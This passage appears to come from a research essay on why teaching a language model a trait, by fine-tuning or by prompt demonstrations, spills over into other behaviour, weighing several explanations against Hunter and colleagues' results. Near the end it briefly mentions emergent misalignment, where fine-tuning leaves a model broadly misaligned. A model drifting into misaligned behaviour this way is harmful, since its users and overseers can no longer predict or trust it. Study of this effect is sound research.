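Hunter and colleagues found that spillover was about a quarter of the on-target effect whichever method they used, and any explanation has to fit that result. The ratio should have been clearly lower for demonstrations than for fine-tuning if attribution normally kept demonstrations within their task, or if economy made training much broader than prompting. Neither seems to affect typical spillover much, at least after light training. Attribution still explains what happens when a prompt labels its examples, and economy remains the best available explanation for the bird names.

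The dose explanation fits the finding well because it attributes differences in spillover to how strongly each method teaches the trait. The Bayesian account correctly predicts similar amounts of spillover, but it also suggests that both methods should have the same side effects, which they didn't. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is roughly right about the direction of the changes but doesn't explain why the teaching method matters.

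The finding says little about similar inputs, because the study didn't measure spread to distant subjects.

None of the five explanations accounts for drift, which may come from fine-tuning undoing part of a model's training as an assistant. Zhang and colleagues raise a similar possibility for emergent misalignment. A prompt can't change the weights, so this is one way training could change unrelated behavior even when the examples teach nothing in particular.
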